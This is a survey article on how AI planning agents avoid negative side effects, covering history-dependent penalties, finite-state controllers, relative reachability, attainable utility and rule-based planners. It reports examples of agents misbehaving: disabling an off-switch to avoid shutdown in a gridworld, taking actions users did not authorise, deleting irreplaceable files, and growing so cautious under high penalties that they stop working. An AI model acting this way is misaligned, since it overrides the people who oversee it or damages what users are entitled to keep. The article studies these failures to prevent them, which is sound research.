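# Avoiding negative side effects in AI planning: history-dependent penalties and finite-state controllers

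## What a negative side effect is, and why a penalty on each action can miss it

In artificial intelligence, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's behaviour that the agent's model or objective does not mention. An agent is any program or robot that chooses actions to reach a goal. A common example of a negative side effect is a self-driving car splashing people on the pavement. The car's designers give it a road map, the traffic rules and the objective of reaching its destination as quickly as possible, but nothing in the model concerns splashing people. The car therefore takes puddles at full speed and drenches people nearby, while fully meeting its objective.

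Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, add that a user may tolerate an occasional splash from a car but object to constant splashing. Whether a trip was acceptable then depends on how often the car drove fast through puddles, so no one can judge it from a single crossing.

The term "negative side effect" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists side effects among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract some reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall,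 and it may not be feasible to write a penalty for every such harm. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot can cause a large disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room or a street tends to reflect what people want.

Negative side effects have occurred in real systems too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust. Sometimes the objective is sound but the system lacks information. Self-driving cars in Boston correctly avoided obstacles,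 but they stopped for seagulls that would not move because they lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. Designers also leave things out on purpose. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies planners that ignore some possible outcomes of an action to save computing time. If a pavement robot's planner ignores a 10% chance of sliding into the street, the robot may have to work out a new plan while standing in traffic.

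Language-model agents with access to email accounts and file systems have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of runs made a change that the user had not authorised. Among runs that met the goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, which had no goal condition to fail and for which any action before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this combination "harmful success" and notes that a finished task reassures the user, who then has less reason to look for damage.

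### States, policies and trajectories

Most of the formal work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard components as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For the car, a state might record position and speed, an action might be "north, fast", and the reward might be minus the time spent.

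A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability to each action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which means a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps ahead is reduced to about 60% of its original value.

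A constrained MDP adds one or more costs c(s, a). The planner still maximises reward, but only among policies whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, which matters a lot for puddles.

### The formal definition

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define a negative side effect as an event that occurs, with some probability, when an agent follows a certain trajectory in a certain environment. A function N gives the probability:

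N(ζ, E) ∈ [0, 1]

Here ζ is the trajectory and E is the environment. The environment is included because the same route does no harm on a dry day. The agent does not need to know N, and usually doesn't. A separate function gives the penalty, which also depends on the user's tolerance, so two passengers can agree on how often the car splashed people but disagree on how much it matters.

A side effect is Markovian when a single state and action determine whether it occurs. Driving fast through a puddle beside a pedestrian is a Markovian side effect if even one splash is too many, and so is forwarding an email to the wrong person. A side effect that depends on several steps of the trajectory is non-Markovian, because the current state and action aren't enough to identify it. Examples include splashing pedestrians too many times and acting before asking, since the same email may be acceptable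 or not depending on what came earlier.

Whether a side effect is Markovian depends on what the state includes. If the car's state had a count of fast crossings, it would record when a crossing took the count over the limit, and the harm would be Markovian. Srivastava and colleagues describe their car's state as Markovian for navigation but the side effect as non-Markovian with respect to that state.

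A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with N equal to zero on every trajectory it can produce, and unavoidable otherwise. The pavement robot has a 2% chance of sliding into the street even at low speed, so if every route runs along the street, the slide counts as unavoidable however rare it is. Avoidability also depends on the available actions. The 2020 overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues treats puddles as unavoidable when every road to the destination has them. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 driving experiments, the car can always avoid the splash by slowing down, if the user will accept some delay (a slow move costs 2 and a fast one costs 1). The accepted loss on the main task is called the slack.

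### Two kinds of specification gap

A specification gap is the difference between what people want from an agent and what its stated objective, constraints and model contain. The car's specification can have a gap in either of two places.

A negative side effect may come from a gap in the objective. For example, the state records puddles and pedestrians, and the transition model is accurate, but the reward has no term for splashing pedestrians. Once somebody notices the harm, they can fix the objective by adding that term.

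The state may also lack the features needed to describe the harm. In one version of the 2022 driving experiments, the agent learned penalties from its speed alone, without knowing where the puddles and pedestrians were. The feedback then conflicted, because a person disapproved of driving fast in one place and approved of it in another, and no penalty that depends only on speed can fit both answers. As a result, the agent avoided side effects less well, as did a box-pushing robot whose state omitted the type of floor.

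The state may lack a fact about the present, such as whether there is a puddle on the road, which a puddle detector would supply. It may also lack a fact about the past, such as how many puddles the car has already driven through at speed, which no sensor pointed at the road will show.

### Optimising some of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions a harm missing from the objective does not stay minor, even if it looks minor at first. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also strictly increases with each attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that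 covers only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot pushes this proxy towards its highest feasible value.

If the process settles at a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

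Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the floors are and on the shape of the trade-offs. Their main theorem uses the condition that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any u, however bad, optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or below in the limit, provided that any one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor.

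Their example is a content recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum gives about 7.1 to each of those two and nothing to diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1.

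The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions. With a floor at zero, the recommender loses about 30% of the achievable utility, and losses are unlimited only when the floors are very low. The car is closer to the bounded case, since a trip has only so many puddles. It sacrifices pedestrians' dry clothes completely for a few seconds and does no further damage. The loss also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, whereas with tight enough limits on capability, even a proxy with modest information can do some good.

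Listing every attribute is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a restaurant example in which an agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and the agent measures both accurately. If the objective trades one off against the other at the wrong rate, the agent's best plan gives up satisfaction entirely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The robot can keep the omitted attributes unchanged, or the person can revise the proxy as the world changes. Both solutions deal with attributes of a state, which one could in principle measure at a single moment. The complaint about the car concerns a count over a whole trip, so a designer can know exactly what the harm is and still be unable to express it as a penalty on each action.

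### Why the penalties do not add up

A car drives along a road with two puddles and can cross each one fast or slow. It returns to the same speed between them, so its state on reaching the second puddle doesn't depend on how it crossed the first. The user doesn't mind one fast crossing per trip but objects to two. The designer tries to express this with a penalty p(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action, summed over the trip.

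A trip with a fast crossing at only the first puddle must have a total penalty of zero. Since no penalty is negative, every action on that trip must have a penalty of zero, including the fast crossing. The same is true of a trip with a fast crossing at only the second puddle. A trip with fast crossings at both puddles consists entirely of actions from these two trips, so its total penalty is also zero. The user wanted that total to be more than zero, so no choice of penalties on individual actions can meet the user's requirements.

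Negative charges do not help either. Write P(x, y) for the total penalty when the car takes the first puddle at speed x and the second at speed y. Because the charges add,

P(fast, fast) = P(fast, slow) + P(slow, fast) − P(slow, slow)

and all three terms on the right have to be zero. Discounting changes nothing so long as the four trips have the same number of steps, since it multiplies the charge at each puddle by a fixed factor. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the limit in their own 2022 method, which learns a penalty for each state and action and so cannot handle a trajectory penalty that does not split into such a sum.

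A designer could give up on making the single crossing free and charge a little for each one.

| First puddle | Second puddle | User's view | Total at a charge of 1 per fast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | acceptable | 0 |
| fast | slow | acceptable | 1 |
| slow | fast | acceptable | 1 |
| fast | fast | not acceptable | 2 |

This at least puts the bad trip last. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, with two states, two actions, and three acceptable policies out of four. No reward that depends only on the current state and action makes exactly those three tie for best, though one can place all three above the fourth.

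But a correct ranking doesn't ensure that the car drives as intended. Suppose that, as in the 2022 experiments, taking a puddle fast saves 1 unit of cost. If the penalty for each fast crossing is below 1, the car takes both puddles fast, and if it is above 1, the car takes both slowly. At exactly 1, all four trips tie, so the planner may choose the bad one.

Setting a different penalty for each puddle works better. If the first has no penalty and the second has a heavy one, the car crosses fast once and then slows down, which is what the user wanted. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any fixed policy that picks one action per state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. However, separate penalties fail when trips vary. If the first puddle has dried up, the car should take the second one fast, but the heavy penalty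 stops it. The right choice at the second puddle depends on what happened at the first, which the state does not record. Skalse and Abate make a similar observation about agents with several rewards to balance, where the best action may depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.

The puddle example is not a contrived exception. Abel and colleagues give the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which no Markovian reward captures if the state is only a position. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets matched no Markovian reward.

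A constrained MDP can limit the average number of fast crossings, but it does not guarantee at most one on each trip. It can express some objectives that a single reward cannot. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no Markovian reward ranks policies in the same way as "maximise this, provided that reaches a threshold". But *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the constraint's guarantee is statistical and does not forbid individual violations, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions. Suppose each fast crossing counts as 1 and the limit is 1. A car that makes two fast crossings on half its trips and none on the other half meets the limit exactly. It also saves as much time on average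 as a car that makes one per trip, so the planner rates the two equally.

### Enlarging the state, or keeping a memory beside it

The penalty does not account for history. The designer can add history by enlarging the state to record position, speed and the number of fast crossings so far, or by leaving the state unchanged and keeping a separate memory alongside it.

Enlarging the state to track one known harm keeps the number of states manageable. The maps in the 2022 driving experiments have 225 cells, which at two speeds makes 450 combinations of place and speed. A count that takes the values 0, 1 and "2 or more" raises that to 1,350. But each added harm multiplies the total, so ten harms with a three-valued count each give 59,049 combinations of counts and more than 26 million states. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that the number of states is often exponential in the number of variables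 that describe a problem. The problem is larger for a designer who does not yet know which facts about the past matter, because the safe course is to record everything, and with four directions and two speeds there are about 10<sup>18</sup> different sequences of twenty moves. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the expanded state can make the main task intractable, and that a changed model may need extensive testing to make sure the change has introduced no new risks.

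They instead use a finite-state controller as the memory. This is a machine with a fixed number of nodes that keeps a summary of the past by updating its node at each observation. For the two-puddle rule, it is a counter with three nodes, "none", "one" and "two or more". It starts at "none", moves to the next node each time it receives the observation "fast through a puddle", and ignores everything else. A labelling function produces the observations by mapping each step of a trajectory to the high-level facts that are true of it, so the controller doesn't need map coordinates. A trip of any length has caused a side effect if the controller ends at "two or more", and has not if it ends at "none" or "one".

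To use this memory, a planner has to pair every state with every node (the result is a product MDP), so three nodes triple the number of states, just as a three-valued count does. The advantages are that the controller keeps only the distinctions that affect the verdict, which a learning method can try to find from examples of good and bad trips, and that the tested navigation model stays unchanged. A fixed number of nodes also limits what the controller can track. In one version of their example, Srivastava and colleagues count a mild side effect when the car drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its trajectory. Three nodes can count to two, but no fixed number of nodes can track a proportion exactly on trips of any length, so a controller for that rule has to approximate it or assume a maximum trip length.

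## Relative reachability: penalising change without knowing which changes are harmful

The puddle counter works only once somebody has recognised splashing as a harm, but an impact penalty can be used without knowing which changes are harmful. It penalises the agent for changing the environment relative to some comparison state, whether the change is good or bad. The penalty is meant to discourage changes the agent can easily avoid, while leaving it willing to make the ones its task requires.

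Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty this form. At each step the agent receives

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β · d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the comparison state (the baseline), d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and a poor choice of either can give the agent a reason to do something nobody wants.

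### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, and it works in a room where nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a grid on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, and the agent is penalised as if it had caused the loss. So it takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they expect the same fault in methods that infer people's wishes from the starting state.

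The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to step in. This baseline fails in a different test, where a vase rides along a belt and will smash at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase smashes in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent incurs a penalty at every remaining step for the difference. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and it does so after collecting the 50 points, a behaviour called offsetting.

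Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a revised version of their paper. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. After that, leaving the vase on the floor is the same as doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty.

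On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase onto the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it smashes, doing nothing on that step would not have saved it. Both teams therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from now on, starting from the actual state and from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps.

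### Measuring what has become harder to reach

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sub>r</sub><sup>N</sup>]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π. With a discount γ<sub>r</sub> of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the probability of ever getting there.

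The simplest deviation measure is 1 − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0)

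Relative reachability measures how much harder each state s is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. It counts states that have become easier to reach as zero and averages over all |S| states.

Suppose a room has ten vases that the agent can break one at a time but never mend, and γ<sub>r</sub> is 1. From the untouched room, the agent can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of what remains, which raises d to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. The total penalty is therefore higher for ten vases than for one, but it deters the first breakage far more than the later ones. The passenger in the two-puddle example wanted the opposite,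 no penalty for the first crossing and a penalty for the second.

In the experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each gridworld. A further test has a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Both pushes make the starting state unreachable, so the simpler measure charges the same for each and the agent takes the shortcut, whichever baseline it uses. Relative reachability gave these results:

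| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | takes the customer's dish | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase on a belt | puts the rescued vase back | passes | fails with γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.99, passes with γ<sub>r</sub> = 1 | passes |
| Box | pushes it into the corner | passes | passes | passes |

The inaction baseline passes the vase test when γ<sub>r</sub> = 1 because the agent can still break the vase at any time, so no state has become unreachable and there is nothing to offset. With discounting, the states that contain a broken vase are a few steps further away than if the agent had done nothing, and even this small difference gives the agent something to offset.

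For every penalty and every test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences that the agent never saw. These passes therefore show that a good value of β exists, but not that a designer who doesn't know what the harm is could find it.

### Which baselines need a memory

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for a move depends only on the state before the move and the action taken, so it is an ordinary Markovian reward. Turner and colleagues point out that their version defines a new MDP. The starting-state baseline needs a record of the state in which the run began, unless every run begins in the same state.

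The inaction baseline makes the penalty depend on time. Suppose the rescued vase is standing beside the belt. In the imagined world, the vase is whole early in the run and in pieces later, so the same actual state can receive different penalties at different times. If the state contains no clock, the penalty is history-dependent. In a deterministic world with a fixed start, adding a clock is enough, and it multiplies the number of states by the length of the run. In a stochastic world, the planner has to track the imagined state as well as the real one. For the driving map with 450 combinations of place and speed, that could mean up to 202,500 pairs. The construction resembles the product MDP, with the imagined world in place of the controller.

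*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the stepwise baseline's lack of memory causes harm. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away. An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode still has a closed door and an intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it. The paper therefore recommends returning to that baseline.

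But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to how it would have been if the agent had not acted. People want the agent to close the door but not put the vase back, because rescuing the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a step in completing a task. Neither baseline distinguishes the two acts. The 2020 experiments do not include the vase on the belt, but the new method would presumably fail that test, because in a deterministic world it gives the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

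This kind of memory does not help with the puddles either. It records what would have happened without the agent, but not what the agent did. A car that has just splashed two groups of pedestrians can reach the same places at the same speeds as a car that drove past them slowly, so relative reachability does not penalise the splashes. If the state recorded whether pedestrians were wet, relative reachability could penalise the splashes, but only lightly, because the change reverses itself as their clothes dry.

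### Attainable utility

Relative reachability treats all states as equally worth reaching, and in its exact form it requires a calculation for every pair of states. Turner and colleagues measure something else, namely how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Scale(s)

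Each i is an auxiliary goal with its own reward function. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now and acted as well as possible afterwards. The action ∅ means doing nothing. Scale(s), the sum of the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ has the same role as β.

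The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in the box test. Their explanation is that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others. For example, a broken machine in a factory interferes with many possible production plans, including the owner's.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent can gain ability by preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut off can achieve nothing, so disabling its off-switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise this. In a gridworld with an off-switch, relative reachability, which counts only losses, let the agent disable the switch.

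The version of attainable utility in the formula above also failed that test, because of a delayed effect. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so its attainable utility is almost the same either way. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, with a discount of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. A planning version, which used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, left the switch alone and passed all five gridworld tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three, failing on the off-switch and the conveyor-belt vase. Turner and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to the baseline and to penalising only losses, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with their choices on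 both.

### SafeLife

Those gridworlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents much harder tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent earns reward by creating or destroying cells, and can wreck patterns by walking near them. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that impact measures needed more research before they would work in large environments that change by themselves.

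In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted attainable utility to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, compared with how those cells would have developed without it. The task reward did not depend on green cells. The table compares attainable utility with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm on the task reward alone. The last column describes a cruder penalty on every cell that differs from its initial value.

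| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, against the unpenalised agent | Cruder penalty, against attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
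| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The cruder penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, so when the world changes by itself, it penalises the agent for changes the agent did not make. Its collapse on the last task fits this explanation, as does what happened with the sushi. On the three static tasks, it protected green cells at least about as well as attainable utility did, but the agent earned less reward.

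These are 2020 results for small networks trained from scratch, and the pattern now matters more than the percentages. Attainable utility reduced side effects on all four tasks, by between a quarter and nearly three quarters. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made things worse, the reverse of what had happened in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation. The agent could also still do serious damage while it was learning.

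### Future tasks and other people's prospects

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects can matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has smashed the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete, where each possible task is to reach a particular state and all are equally likely.

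The plain bonus makes the agent interfere. If a customer eats the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes the dish away. To prevent this, the agent earns the bonus for a future task only to the extent that an imaginary agent, which has done nothing so far, could also complete it. In a deterministic world the value of each task becomes

min(V<sub>i</sub>(s), V<sub>i</sub>(s′))

where V<sub>i</sub>(s) is the discounted value of task i from the actual state and V<sub>i</sub>(s′) is its value from the imagined one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such worlds, an agent with no task of its own can then do no better than to follow the default course.

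They also chose the weight without any knowledge of the harm, by taking the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. With exact calculation, the agent caused no side effects and did not interfere in any of the four gridworlds where the calculation was feasible. In the fifth, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the calculation ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation could handle this puzzle, but the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no bonus. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state prevented no side effects, because collecting a coin already makes that state unreachable.

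All of these measures concern what the agent itself could still do. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that designers should consider what happens to others. They describe a robot truck that has to drive to a factory and leaks oil along the way. A beaver and a raccoon cannot cross the trail of oil, but they can get through if the truck stops to clean a few squares.

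Their setting is classical planning, in which a state is a list of facts that are true or false and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal facts true. They describe three things a planner can minimise on the way to the goal:

- the number of facts that the plan changes
- the number of goals that the plan puts out of reach for other agents, given a list of agents and their possible goals
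- the number of goals that other agents would no longer reach if they kept to particular policies

Counting changed facts requires no information about anyone, but it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The other two measures define harm as the loss of someone else's opportunities. A raccoon that keeps to its usual path may fail to reach its destination even though a detour exists, and only the third measure would count that as harm.

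*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) applies the same idea to MDPs by considering the value functions that other agents might have, meaning how much reward each could still expect from a given state. This captures the harm to the splashed pedestrians better than measures based on the car's own options, provided the list of possible goals includes arriving dry. But whoever writes that list has already worked out much of what counts as harm. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible goals by hand in their examples, and suggest that systems could learn them from data. The model also has to include the relevant facts, such as which squares have oil on them.

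### Good change, harmless change and the weight of the penalty

Krakovna and colleagues argue that β can deter needless damage while still letting an agent make the changes people employ it to make. Their example is an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Walking through a vase saves only a little time, so a moderate penalty outweighs the gain, but making the omelette earns a reward large enough to outweigh the same penalty. A hard rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

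The reply works only if the task rewards are in the right proportion to the penalty. If smashing the vase saved an hour instead of a few seconds, the agent would smash it. If the penalty weight λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, the agent grew more cautious as the weight increased and eventually stopped moving.

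Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, so that any mistakes along the way come from doing too little. This is sensible if a designer can test repeatedly, though the right weight for one task may be wrong for the next. Another reply is that a good measure penalises harmless change only lightly. In SafeLife, attainable utility let the agent push crates around with almost no penalty because it could push them back, whereas the cruder measure penalised every moved crate. However, reversibility is only a rough guide to harm, because some harmful changes can be undone, such as the splash, and some harmless ones can't, such as breaking the egg. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, but this would require some of the knowledge that an impact penalty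 was supposed to do without.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains in ability as well as losses can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses alone. But in their off-switch test with the inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone only when the penalty covered both. A designer who wants an agent that accepts shutdown may therefore have to tolerate one that is also reluctant to make improvements.

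The penalty also misses some harm when the default, doing nothing, has very bad results. If an agent driving a car along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for it. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

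### Tests on language-model agents

The original penalties are difficult to apply to an agent that works through email or a code repository, since nobody can list the states or compute the best policy for each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that attainable utility offers no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often things go wrong. They keep the form of its penalty but compute it from scores that smaller language models give each option open to the main agent. The penalty is the total difference between an option's scores and those of a cautious default option. λ rises after a violation and falls after a step without one, so that the average rate of violations approaches the user's target.

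They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% with no measurable loss in score, which was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always took the cautious option. Each overseer judged a particular matter such as harm or honesty, the cautious option was the one with the fewest violations, and the weight responded to violations that had already been identified, so this is no longer a penalty on change as such.

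Other recent results show the trade-offs of caution where the harm is known. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) penalised coding agents for favours to one another that broke an absent team's software. The penalty cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the share of tasks with any favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, requiring agents to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points.

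Those office tests count only actions that write something. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in settings where reading an item can permanently remove an option the agent needs later. A count of edited records would miss that loss, but a reachability measure would in principle detect it, if anyone could compute one for such an agent.

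## Rules known in advance: giving the planner a memory

Impact penalties are for harms that nobody has identified. When a designer knows exactly what must not happen, the planner can use that rule directly. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gave an early method for doing so. In one of its examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files with no backup. Coding agents caused this kind of loss in 2025 and 2026.

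### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni let the user impose two kinds of condition on a plan. A "don't disturb" condition on a statement C means that if C is true at the start, no action may make it false. For the deleted files, C is "this file is on tape, or it still exists", applied to every file. A weaker "restore" condition lets C become false during the plan, but C must be true again at the end unless the goal requires it to be false. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards.

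"Don't disturb" conditions take priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over "restore" conditions. If the agent can free disk space only by destroying files that have no backup, it must refuse the command. If it can carry out a command only by leaving one file uncompressed, it goes ahead.

Both conditions refer to the starting state, so the agent doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong. It also means "don't disturb" conditions can never contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them. A starting-state baseline made the agent in the sushi test take a customer's dish, but Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem by assuming the agent is the only cause of change. They also assume that the agent has complete information and that its actions have predictable effects.

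Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** keep the action, because the effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront:** keep the action and make sure that the circumstances in which it does harm don't arise.
- **Evade:** satisfy the condition in another way, for example by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
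- **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

For "restore" conditions, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if either of two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose effects can't be undone. Weld and Etzioni did not see this failure in the cases they examined, and they think this is because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

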